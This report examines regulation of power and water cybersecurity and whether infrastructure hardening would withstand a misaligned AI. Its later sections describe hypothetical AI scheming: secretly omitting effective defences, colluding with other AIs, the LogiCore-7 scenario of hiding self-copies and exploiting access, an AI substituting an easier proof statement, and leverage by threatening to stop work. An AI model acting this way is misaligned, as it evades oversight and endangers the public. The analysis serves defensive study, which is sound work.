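These amounts are small compared with the $1 billion at stake. A utility would act if it bore only 2 per cent of the cost of a blackout. Real utilities have more measures to choose from and worse information, but most of the rules below fail for other reasons. They leave out the smallest owners, take years to arrive, or require measures that a capable attacker can get around.

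### Mandatory standards for the bulk grid

The strongest American rules are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which cover the bulk grid, roughly the power stations and high-voltage lines that carry electricity between regions. FERC approved the first of them in 2008. NERC sorts each company's control systems into high, medium and low impact by how much harm their loss could do. Owners of the more important systems must control remote logins, plan for incidents and check for new patches at least every 35 days. Fines for breaking the rules can be large. In 2019 a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations.

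Most systems rank as low impact and face fewer requirements, which made sense when engineers worried about losing one site at a time. But an attacker could hit many small sites together. In March 2026, FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approved a stricter standard to address this risk. The standard requires owners to verify the identity of remote users, protect their passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic to and from low-impact sites that outside networks can reach. An earlier rule required owners to control how suppliers log in to such sites, as Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) explains.

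The new standard applies to 1,673 companies and public bodies. FERC estimates that each of the 406 small ones will spend about $34,000 on it, including paperwork. If all 1,673 spent that much, the total would be about $57 million. The catastrophic attack GovAI describes would do $100 billion in damage, so the standard would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such attack by about 0.06 percentage points. If the real cost were ten times higher, the required reduction would be about 0.6 percentage points, which still seems modest.

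Tammer Haddad, who commented on the proposal as an individual, called it a "detection-only approach" and wanted firm duties to respond. He also asked for regional security centres, which small utilities could share, and a federal task force to support them. FERC replied that the standard already requires a plan for responding to incidents and that NERC was working on guidance. It declined to recommend the task force because it was outside the scope of the proceeding. Haddad's argument is stronger for small owners, because an alarm is of little use to a utility with nobody on duty to notice it.

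Evidence that the CIP standards prevent attacks is indirect. Most documented victims have been small water utilities, which face no comparable rules. But the owners of the bulk grid are also richer and better staffed, so the standards may not explain the difference.

Audits show that utilities can comply with security requirements and still leave gaps. FERC's staff reported in October 2026 that most of what they had examined met the requirements, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a consultant's summary. They also found solar, wind and battery plants that were selling power before anyone had assessed their control systems, including one whose owner took more than a year to register. In other cases, an outside company controlled several operators' plants from one place. Each operator had rated its own part as low impact, although together the plants qualified as medium.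 If one company runs ten 200-megawatt plants, each may look harmless alone, but an intruder at that company could control 2,000 megawatts, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026, FERC approved a new definition of "control center" that should help owners recognise such sites, according to FERC (2026).

Standards also take years to write and put into effect. NERC published the review behind the new low-impact rule in October 2022, sent the rule to FERC in December 2024 and got approval in March 2026. FERC acknowledged that the older rules assumed utilities keep their hardware and software on site. NERC asked for approval of new standards for virtual machines in July 2024, and the standards take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). If the length of hacking tasks that AI systems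 can complete kept growing at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow more than thirtyfold between FERC's approval and that date.

### Where the federal standards stop

The law that gives FERC authority over reliability excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage wires that bring power to homes. Much of the equipment at an American company like the Ukrainian ones attacked in 2015 would therefore fall outside the CIP standards.

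State commissions can fill the gap, but many have not, and most have little authority over utilities owned by towns or by their customers. In February 2024 the Department of Energy and the national association of state utility commissioners published basic security measures for distribution systems, but states don't have to adopt them. Smart chargers, home batteries and rooftop solar panels also connect to distribution systems, so the part of the grid adding internet-connected devices fastest has the fewest federal requirements.

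### Paying utilities to do more

Since 2023, FERC has let utilities treat voluntary spending on approved security measures, such as monitoring inside their own networks, as an investment and earn a return on it for up to five years. For example, a utility that spent $1 million, recovered a fifth each year and earned 10 per cent on the unrecovered balance would make about $300,000 on top of its costs. This removes the bias towards buying equipment, because utilities can now earn a return on monitoring services too.

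The incentive applies only to rates that FERC sets, mainly for transmission and wholesale power. It ends if the security measure it rewards becomes mandatory, and it does little for a town-owned utility that has no shareholders and sets its own rates. FERC had proposed a larger reward, which would have let utilities earn a higher profit on security investments, but dropped it from the final rule. There is little public evidence that the incentive has raised spending.

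Grants go to utilities that the incentive doesn't cover. In 2021 Congress gave the Department of Energy $250 million over five years for the security of rural and municipal utilities. Split equally among the roughly 2,900 town-owned and customer-owned electric utilities, that would be about $17,000 each per year, a small fraction of one specialist's salary. The money covered fiscal years 2022 to 2026, a period that ended in September. Several bipartisan bills on grid security were pending in Congress in November, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). The department also has a five-year programme, Project Armor, to assess and upgrade energy sites.

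Small utilities would probably get more from sharing security services than from separate grants. If a hundred utilities split the cost of five analysts equally, each pays a hundredth of what it would pay to hire five of its own. Attackers broke into 22 Danish energy companies in 2023, and *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) blames the breaches on a lack of barriers inside the companies' networks. But SektorCERT, a monitoring centre that Danish utilities run jointly, noticed the attacks and helped the companies shut the intruders out.

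Kramer and colleagues, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, propose larger sums for companies whose failure could cause a catastrophe. They want the government to require these companies to verify every user and divide their networks, and to help pay for this through direct funding or tax credits. A utility could pass unused credits to the security firm it hires. This would help utilities owned by towns and cooperatives, since most pay no income tax and couldn't use the credits themselves.

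More money doesn't guarantee faster progress, however. The US defence department, with far more money and expertise than any utility, aims to finish the same changes to its IT by 2027. Kramer and colleagues report that the department's first target for some OT systems is 2030, and that its targets for others are several years later.

### A water rule that lasted seven months

The water sector has no equivalent of NERC. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to use its existing authority by telling states to check the security of control systems when they inspect public water systems, which they do every few years. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new duty without following the procedure for new rules, and that water system inspectors were not qualified to assess computer security. A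 federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and EPA withdrew it in October, a month before hackers took over the controller at Aliquippa.

A 2018 law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and write an emergency plan every five years. They tell EPA when they have finished but don't have to send in the assessment or fix what they find. About four in five community water systems are too small to be covered, including the one in Hale Center, the Texas town that fought off 37,000 login attempts.

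Water systems often failed to meet even this light requirement. Over 70 per cent of those EPA inspected had violated the basic requirements it sets. A rule changes little if nobody checks compliance for years, and EPA inspects only a small share of water systems. The fine in the example would not deter an owner who expects no audit.

### The emergency order on foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment on the grid. His order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the energy secretary block the purchase or installation of equipment that is linked to certain foreign countries and poses an undue risk. It covers transformers, relays, PLCs, batteries and inverters, along with their software and remote access. The countries are those under American arms embargoes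 or sanctions, including China, Russia and Iran, and the secretary can add others.

The order prohibits nothing until the Department of Energy decides which equipment poses the risk, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026). The department took comments until 9 October, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026), and its rules were due by 24 December 2026.

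The secretary can also make owners isolate, monitor or replace equipment installed before the order, which most rules leave alone. Before ordering a replacement, according to National Law Review's *Grid Security Redux*, the secretary must consider whether secure substitutes exist and whether the grid would stay reliable without the old equipment. Substitutes may take time. The department is offering up to $237 million to expand American production of grid parts, but full applications are not due until February 2027.

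*Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that companies in the industry support the order's aim but want restrictions to depend on what a device can do, not on where it comes from. Manufacturers also say that the origin of software can be hard to establish, according to *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026). The companies have an interest in cheap imports, but recent attacks support their argument against restricting devices by origin, because the targets included Israeli, American and German controllers.

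The order is best suited to countering a foreign government that requires its manufacturers to build in a hidden way to switch equipment off. A misaligned AI would use whichever remote connection was easiest to capture, including an American manufacturer's. The order's power to restrict remote access would help against both, but only for equipment with the foreign links it describes. It also covers only lines of 69,000 volts or more and, like the CIP standards, leaves out local distribution.

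Utilities may be slow to respond to this order because a similar one did not last. President Trump issued the earlier order in May 2020, President Biden suspended it in January 2021, and it lapsed that May. A utility choosing equipment that will last twenty years has reason to doubt that the current order will still apply in five years.

### European rules for operators and for products

The European Union regulates both the companies that run infrastructure and the makers of their equipment. Its NIS2 directive requires operators in 18 sectors, including energy and water, to manage their cyber risks, check their suppliers and send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. It makes senior managers responsible for compliance. Fines for the most important operators can reach €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the example, a fine of that size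 would be more than enough, as long as the operator expected an inspection.

Member states had to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but most missed the deadline, and the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them. Poland still had no such law when attackers struck its wind farms and heat plants in December 2025, so the attack is not evidence for or against the directive. NIS2 also generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, which leaves out many small water utilities, as American law also does.

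The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead. Anyone who sells a product with software in the EU will have to ship it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, then provide free security updates for as long as customers can be expected to use it, normally at least five years. Under the law, the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting starts in September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of turnover.

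Of these rules, the Cyber Resilience Act suits small utilities best, because a town only has to buy a new controller. A device that ships without a shared factory password protects even a buyer who never reads the manual. The Act should also help buyers outside Europe, since companies such as Siemens and Rockwell sell worldwide and have little reason to make a less secure version for other markets. But its main duties don't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes them. If controllers last 20 years, only about 15 per cent would be new three years after that date. Engineers can also turn off secure defaults.

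### Liability for software makers

Equipment makers also have little incentive to invest in security. Buyers can't easily tell a secure controller from an insecure one, as Forescout's finding about certified products suggests, so a maker that spends more on security can't charge more for it. Requiring makers to pay for damage caused by insecure equipment would give them a reason to spend more.

American courts usually hold the hacked company responsible to its customers, not the maker of the software that let the hackers in. Surnow finds no clear precedent for suing software makers and notes that SolarWinds, whose software spread a major attack in 2020, was not held liable. She thinks the government should decide whether software makers are liable for insecure products, as carmakers are for unsafe cars. The EU has gone further with new product liability rules, which apply to products sold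 from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and don't require injured people to prove negligence. Individuals can claim for injury and damage to private property, but utilities can't claim for their own losses. A family injured by a chemical leak might be able to sue the maker of a faulty safety controller, but the plant's owner would need another legal basis for a claim.

Liability works poorly for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. A controller maker worth $20 million will lose at most $20 million, whether an attack costs society $30 million or $30 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgement-proof problem, and it is a standard argument for setting safety rules in advance where the worst possible harm is large. Liability also tends to come late, because a victim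 can sue only after an attack and must then prove what went wrong, which takes several years.

When a misaligned AI attacks, it isn't following a user's instructions, so the developer would be the obvious company to sue. But American law is unsettled on whether developers are liable for what their models do, and Surnow wants the government to clarify that too.

### What insurance can and can't do

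Insurers can check a utility's security. Before selling a cyber policy, many now ask whether a company requires a second proof of identity for remote logins and keeps offline backups. A small utility that has never had a security audit may answer these questions for the first time on an insurance form. But the policy covers only the utility's own losses, so the insurer has a reason to prevent the utility's $10 million loss but not the rest of the $1 billion in damage. Insurance would create a stronger incentive if utilities were liable for more of that damage, because their premiums would then rise with the harm they could cause.

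Catastrophic attacks are also hard to insure, because insurers rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. The world's insurers collect roughly $15 billion a year in cyber premiums, so a $100 billion attack would cost more than six years of that income. Lloyd's of London told its members in 2022 to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. It isn't clear how this exclusion would apply to an AI acting without a government's backing. An insurer and a victim might argue about it for years, so utilities can't count on the payout.

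### Compliance without security

Critics of mandatory standards say that companies learn to pass audits instead of keeping intruders out. The 2026 audit findings and the design of many rules support this criticism. For example, a utility that checks for patches every 35 days can be compliant even if attackers exploit a flaw on day two.

Defenders of minimum security rules usually reply that most victims so far lacked even the basics. A rule against factory passwords would have protected the 2023 victims even if their owners had complied only to satisfy regulators. This argument holds against today's less skilled attackers, but it is weaker against an AI that can find new flaws, because the listed measures are designed for attackers who mostly use known ones.

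Regulators could instead require results and test them. NERC's standards already do this for black-start units, which operators must test at least once every three years. A similar rule could make each large utility show that it can disconnect its control network from the outside and keep the power on for a week, or that a hired team with a valid password can't damage its largest transformers. Such tests would cost more than an audit of documents, and a badly run one could cause an outage. But the results would matter whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI, and the tests wouldn't become outdated each time a new hacking method appeared.

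### Who pays, and who decides

Customers eventually pay for most security, and the burden depends almost entirely on the size of the utility. The table spreads three costs over ten years, assuming that a monitoring analyst costs $120,000 a year and that small and large utilities face the same prices.

| Yearly cost per customer | 2,000 customers | 20,000 customers | 1 million customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
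| The $2 million measure | $100 | $10 | $0.20 |
| Five analysts, day and night | $300 | $30 | $0.60 |
| FERC's low-impact standard | $1.70 | $0.17 | less than $0.01 |

The average household pays about $2,260 a year for electricity. At a large company, the costs in the first two rows would together add less than 0.05 per cent to that bill, so cost is a weak objection. In a town with 2,000 customers they would add about 18 per cent, and few councils that voted for such an increase would be re-elected. A small town would need a cheaper measure than this one, but cost would still be a stronger objection there than at a large company. Federal money therefore helps small utilities most, and a rule that gives them neither money nor a shared service will probably produce paperwork, or a lawsuit like the one that ended EPA's policy.

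The states in that case also objected to federal officials telling local utilities how to run their systems. Local staff do know their equipment better, and a rule written for a city's waterworks can make no sense for a village well. But an attack on one town's utility can harm people elsewhere, because power stations need water and regional blackouts can cross state lines.

The power industry has worked under a compromise for nearly two decades: NERC, an industry body, drafts the security standards, and a federal agency approves and enforces them. The American Water Works Association, one of the two groups that fought EPA's policy in court, has backed a similar body for water, and members of Congress introduced a bill to create one in 2024 and again in 2025. People who understand water systems would then write the rules, but they would include the companies that must obey them. The process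 can also be slow. For electricity, it took more than three years to get from a review of low-impact sites to an approved rule.

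## Would hardening hold against an AI more capable than its defenders?

Rules and subsidies can get utilities to install the defences that engineers know today. But a misaligned AI might be better than those engineers and their AI tools at finding ways around those defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks the most important systems could still withstand such an AI. Several AI researchers have responded to his argument claim by claim.

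### Buterin's argument

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and others. It describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts the scenario's timetable for the sake of argument but objects that the scenario gives better tools only to the attacker. In it, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people defend themselves with roughly today's technology. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in every building. For a water utility, the equivalent would be new controllers and gateways.

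Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, doubts that people will build defences just because they can. Replying under Kokotajlo's repost of the essay, he asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared. Utilities' choices support his doubt, since they turn down security measures whose benefits to society would be many times their cost.

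Buterin concedes that if only the attacker had a superhuman bug-finder, it would find many software flaws. But if equally good tools are openly available, developers can run them on every change before release, leaving few flaws for an attacker to find. He expects software security to eventually strongly favour defenders for this reason.

His evidence is that bugs per 1,000 lines have been falling in code that programmers write with the best security techniques. This trend comes from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, so it is a rough guide at most, and the software in a typical pumping station is very different from the code surveyed. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write code without such flaws, people should doubt that superintelligence is so powerful. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks secure code is impossible, but it doesn't show that the copies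 would choose to write it.

Buterin expects flaws to survive in two places. One is software whose purpose is hard to state exactly, because human intentions are complicated. The other is code that isn't critical to security, because companies will use cheaper programming to write more of it instead of making it safer. He thinks neither exception covers the question "can an attacker gain root access to the thing keeping us alive?" (Root access is full control of a computer.)

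Buterin's argument is only partly right for a power plant. "No outsider may take full control of this PLC" is a clear requirement, and engineers could prove that the software meets it. But an attacker can do harm without full control, and whether it is safe to open a particular breaker depends on the load, the other lines and the reason for opening it, so it is a question of intentions. Unimportant code also matters more in a plant than Buterin allows, because intruders usually reach the control network through office computers.

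He also argues that defences don't have to defeat an attack completely. An AI that already holds a powerful position has reason not to attack if the attack is likely to fail even in part. Suppose its position gives it 60 per cent of what it wants, a successful takeover would give it everything, and a failed one would give it nothing. Attacking is then better on average than keeping its position only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent.

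Suppose the takeover also requires capturing 20 separate systems. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of capturing each one, it captures all 20 with a probability of 82 per cent, so it attacks. If hardening lowers the chance for each system to 95 per cent, the probability falls to 36 per cent and the AI holds back. Small improvements can therefore deter a very capable attacker if the systems fail independently. But if all 20 run the same supplier's software, one flaw may let the AI capture them all.

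Deterrence fails against an AI with nothing to lose, like the one in Barten and Martin's blitz.

Buterin names three conditions for his argument to hold, and hardening addresses only the second. The police and armies that protect people must not all answer to the same AI. That AI must not be able to hack every country's defences at once. And it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

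### A small core that has to be right

In *Vitalik*, a translation of an essay on formal verification, Buterin (2026) recommends that defenders split software into a secure core and insecure outer parts, and he predicts that this will happen. The outer programs would run in sandboxes with only the permissions they need. Developers would verify the core, keep it small and try to shrink it further. The sandboxes would limit the damage from a flaw in an outer program, but a flaw in the core could compromise the whole system. His examples of cores include operating-system kernels, Ethereum and the systems behind internet-connected devices.

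The helicopter that DARPA's hackers failed to take over had roughly this design. In a plant, the core could be a gateway that decides which commands reach the PLCs, and the outer programs would be the screens, databases and analysis tools. Buterin thinks proofs work best where the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. A gateway fits because engineers can state a limit on breaker commands in a line or two, but they can't state the goal of keeping a whole grid stable that simply.

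Buterin gives examples of proofs that gave false assurance. One verified cryptographic library produced different keys from the same input on different computers, because its developers hadn't finished proving the part written for one kind of processor. An AI that Buterin was using replaced the statement it was meant to prove with an easier one. He noticed, but a misaligned AI could pick a substitute that is much harder to spot.

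His remedy is to state the same intention in several ways and have a computer check that they agree. For a breaker controller, engineers could write a short list of rules, operators could supply records of past emergencies with the right response to each, and a programmer could write a slow, easy-to-read version of the program. An AI trying to hide a gap would have to find one that all three had left open. This takes little effort for a gateway but is much less practical for all of a control room's software.

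Buterin calls AI's skill at finding software flaws a severe but temporary problem, and quotes Mozilla's view that flaws are finite and defenders can now find them all. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such optimism reduces security to whether the good model beats the bad one, even though the same abilities help both attackers and defenders. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, expects defenders to struggle with tens of thousands of new flaws in the near term. It calls a later AI "umbrella" over cyberdefence speculative, partly because few countries would want to hand their security to a handful of American or Chinese companies.

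These views are mostly about different periods. Even if Buterin is right about the final balance, a misaligned AI could win by striking before the world reaches it. An attack can also be over very quickly. According to Lawfare, the SQL Slammer worm scanned over 90 per cent of the internet in less than ten minutes in 2003. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier.

### What is a six-month lead worth?

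Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI with enough time could foil any particular plan of attack, but he doubts it would have enough. If the best aligned AI were six months behind the misaligned one, he fears it would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to delay that company by more than three months.

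How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of hacking task that AI systems can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the leader can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival. In the faster case Kokotajlo has in mind, AI systems speed up AI research. If that cut the doubling time to one month, the ratio would be 64.

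Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might advance, replies that a takeover and the physical infrastructure it requires would take years to roll out, so a six-month lead matters much less. An AI that needs robots, factories and drivers to hold a power grid can't get them in six months, and its rivals will have caught up with its current abilities long before it has them in place.

Davidson's reply is strongest against an AI that seeks lasting control. An AI that wants a few days of chaos needs no factories, and the defenders also have physical work to do. If the leading AI finds a flaw today and the defenders' AI finds it once it has caught up, the exposure window is the lead plus the time the defenders need to install a fix. The table compares a cloud provider that needs one week to do this with a plant that needs about 31 weeks on average because it stops only once a year.

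| Attacker's lead | Cloud provider exposed for | Plant exposed for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 week | 31 weeks |
| 3 months | 14 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 6 months | 27 weeks | 57 weeks |

Almost all of the cloud provider's exposure comes from the attacker's lead, so a close race between AI companies would protect it well. The plant would remain exposed for more than half a year even if its defenders had an AI as good as the attacker's. A PLC that accepts commands from anyone is exposed until its owner replaces it or puts a filter in front of it, however good the defenders' AI is.

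Public tests suggest that AI companies currently have only short leads over one another. In May 2026, an OpenAI model matched the result that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had achieved in April on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". But outsiders can compare only the models that companies let them test.

A short lead could also become permanent. Kokotajlo imagines the leading AIs helping their companies to buy, merge with or outcompete the others, partly through political manoeuvring, which would leave no trailing AI to catch up. Buterin argues the opposite side but reaches a similar conclusion, that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead. He therefore wants advanced AI to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, though that would also put strong hacking tools in more hands.

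### Defences that never get built

Abram Demski, who posts as abramdemski, warned that misaligned AIs could fail to build defences, or build poor ones. The danger is greatest in a world like that of *AI 2027*, where the best AIs all belong to one coalition and would build every advanced defence.

An AI could run many impressive defence projects and leave out the few that would work, and Kokotajlo thinks people mostly wouldn't notice. He compares this with the public's view of OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders cared a great deal about preventing concentrations of power, he writes, they would be pioneering better ways to govern their own company and lobbying to make those ways compulsory. He says they aren't, but that few people treat this as proof of bad intent, because experts don't agree that the company obviously should.

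Davidson intended his check, in which human experts independently list defences, for the company that owns the AI. If the experts' 50 ideas included a great one missing from the AI's list, the company could train the AI not to hold back. He concedes that a company is unlikely to make this much effort and that it isn't clear how much the check would help.

The two lists would also be hard to compare. If an honest AI's list would share only half its entries with the experts' list, 25 of the experts' ideas would be missing from the AI's list for innocent reasons, and a deliberate omission would be hard to pick out among them. The experts' list is still useful, because people can build what the AI left out even if they never learn why it was missing.

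AI risk researcher Lukas Finnveden thinks Kokotajlo's comparison understates the power of the people in charge. He argues that a few campaigners can't change what OpenAI does, but the US government and most of civil society acting together could, and that a company's whole staff has that kind of power over its own AIs. Kokotajlo accepts this for a company whose staff all distrust the AI, but he had imagined one whose leaders trust it while a few junior employees worry. They therefore disagree mostly about how suspicious the people in charge would be.

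This kind of sabotage is easier to catch in infrastructure than in most fields, because engineers already know much of what they need, including existing defences such as one-way gateways, hard-wired relays and protocols that check the sender. An AI adviser that kept steering a utility away from these defences would contradict published advice from several governments. An AI that built each defence slightly badly would be harder to catch. A proof checker could reject some of the bad work in small programs, but nothing comparable exists for a network design or a maintenance plan.

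### Would several misaligned AIs work together?

A utility could ask AIs from different companies to check one another's work. Finnveden warns that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be able and motivated to overthrow people together and share the gains. Demski adds that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so using AIs from more companies might not bring much variety.

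Another commenter, GideonF, suggests that one AI might do better by siding with people. It could help defeat two others in return for, say, 80 per cent of future resources, instead of the third it would get from a three-way split. Davidson adds that a single defector could expose the rest, and that people can make credible promises through courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust one another. He compares them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning.

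If each AI independently had a 20 per cent chance of telling people about a plot, the chance that at least one would do so would be 49 per cent with three AIs and 89 per cent with ten. But if all ten had learned the same goals from the same data, the chance would stay near 20 per cent.

Finnveden supports offering AIs deals but doesn't rely on them. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. He also thinks that once AIs are capable enough, people could no longer judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. An AI that told a utility's staff their security software was hiding an intruder might be warning them or trying to get them to switch off their best defence.

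The closest evidence on cooperation between AIs is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined unprompted. It shows how easily closely related agents can coordinate, but is weak evidence about models from rival companies, which might have different goals.

### A secure grid is not enough to win

Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's defences could prevent a sudden, total victory for the AI, but doubts that they would stop it from winning in the end. Even if France's power grid could resist superintelligent hacking, he writes, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones that the AI had built with the industry of the United States and China.

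Finnveden replies that Buterin's condition about police and armies is meant to cover this, because the AI might not control all the military forces even inside the United States. He suggests that different companies' AIs could run different military units. But he is sceptical of the idea, since those AIs might all be misaligned and cooperate with each other.

Barten and Martin state a general rule that an attacker breaks the entire defence if it wins in any single domain that is enough for a takeover. Suppose there are five such domains, and the defences have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding in each. The chance that all five hold is then 59 per cent. Making infrastructure perfectly secure would raise this to only 66 per cent, because the AI could still win in one of the other four.

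Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, considers nuclear weapons the biggest of the other dangers. In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, he recommends Steven Byrnes's 2022 analysis, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, which discusses in some depth how to defend nuclear weapons. Securing infrastructure such as the water supply would do little to protect people from an AI that could launch existing missiles or trick a government into launching them.

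Barten and Martin also point out that a defensive AI has to obey the law and an attacker doesn't. A security company's AI may have few legal powers outside its clients' own computers, and a police AI could act only in its own country and only after someone had broken a law. Hardening mostly avoids these limits because a utility can change its own equipment at any time.

Buterin prefers hardening to hunting down attackers, because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and use it for its own ends. Kokotajlo agrees where hardening works, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He would judge each threat separately. Infrastructure probably needs both hardening and pursuit of attackers, because even a well-protected utility benefits if someone can find and shut down the machines attacking it.

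### An AI that already has a login

A misaligned AI might not need to break in. If a power company lets an AI open and close breakers at 200 substations to balance the load, memory-safe code would carry out the AI's commands and a verified controller would accept them as valid, even with every patch installed. One-way gateways would not help either, because the company chose to let the AI's commands through.

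Barten and Martin describe a hypothetical AI, LogiCore-7, that runs a logistics network and has passed every alignment test. It uses its legitimate access to hide copies of itself, which it describes as protection against faults, and exploits small flaws to get into the control systems of partner warehouses. An outside security agency notices unusual encrypted traffic between LogiCore-7's servers and those control systems, other monitors notice that it is using too much computing power, and staff isolate it in time.

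The monitors in this story succeed because LogiCore-7 does things it has no permission to do. An AI that stayed within its permissions would set off neither alarm. Its owners could limit the damage only by limiting what it may command. Buterin's secure core is most useful here, because the AI becomes one of the outer programs and the core enforces its permissions.

The limits should also apply to the combined total for all accounts that run the same AI model. If each account could disconnect at most 300 megawatts, it would take seven accounts to exceed the 1,800-megawatt loss that Britain's grid operator plans for. Seven human operators are unlikely to conspire, but seven copies of one model may act alike even without exchanging messages. A shared limit would make the AI less useful to the company, because part of its value is that it can coordinate the whole grid at once.

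Companies can also require a person to approve dangerous commands. Suppose reviewers mistakenly approve one harmful request in 100. An AI that can keep asking has a 63 per cent chance of getting a harmful command approved within 100 attempts. If the company suspends the AI at the first refusal, the chance falls to 1 per cent. But reviewers also refuse harmless requests. If the AI makes 200 harmless requests a day and reviewers refuse 2 per cent of them, the company would have to suspend it four times a day. The company would soon stop doing so unless reviewers flagged only the few refusals that suggest an attack.

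Limits on the commands an AI can issue do not stop it from giving harmful advice. An AI that plans maintenance could put off inspecting the most important transformers, giving a plausible reason each time. It could also recommend the supplier whose equipment is easiest to control remotely. Protecting against this requires people who know enough to disagree, or a separately developed AI.

The AI could also gain leverage by refusing to work. A company that had relied on it for ten years might have nobody left who could balance the grid without it, so a threat to stop would be serious even if the AI never sent a harmful command. Software security doesn't protect against that threat, but field crews and regular practice at running the system without the AI do, and they become more valuable as the AI takes over more of the work.

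### Near human level, far ahead, or without rivals

Against an AI about as capable as a skilled human, hardening should work for much the same reasons it works against people. GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, and human red teams failed to reach the controls of DARPA's helicopter. The main difference is that the AI could run many copies of itself and so attack many more targets at once. Misaligned rivals are also less of a worry at this level, because people can still check much of what their AI tools produce.

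Herd thinks that defences like Buterin's apply to this kind of AI but not to one that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap, possibly a crucial one, that would improve safety for months to years. If he is right, utilities should start with work they can finish in that time, changing passwords and installing gateways before they replace PLCs.

Listing attacks and countering each one is not enough against an AI far more capable than its defenders. Demski thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people could foresee. Proofs and one-way gateways don't depend on foreseeing the method, but they still depend on assumptions about hardware and people. Buterin notes that even when encryption software is perfectly secure, someone a few metres away can still extract its secret key by recording fluctuations in the electrical signals.

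The people who run a system may be easier to get past than its hardware. An engineer with a laptop can bypass a one-way gateway, and a superhuman AI might persuade or pay one to do it. Buterin proposes giving each person a loyal AI, running on their own device, that warns them about manipulation. He thinks protecting the officials, programmers and others who make the important decisions would be enough. The loyal AI could be somewhat weaker than the manipulator, because the person and the AI would judge the message together.

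That answer fails if nobody has a loyal AI. Kokotajlo points out that in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, people never learn how to make AIs loyal to anyone, and the only company close to the leader also has a misaligned AI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, thinks it may matter more whether people learn to tell if an AI is aligned, and that the AIs would have to stop them from learning this.

Without an aligned rival AI, utilities could rely only on defences that people can check for themselves, such as a short specification with a proof, a relay with no software or a disconnected cable. Even these would last only as long as utilities chose to keep them. An AI that governments and companies trusted could persuade utilities to replace the old relays with networked ones to save money.
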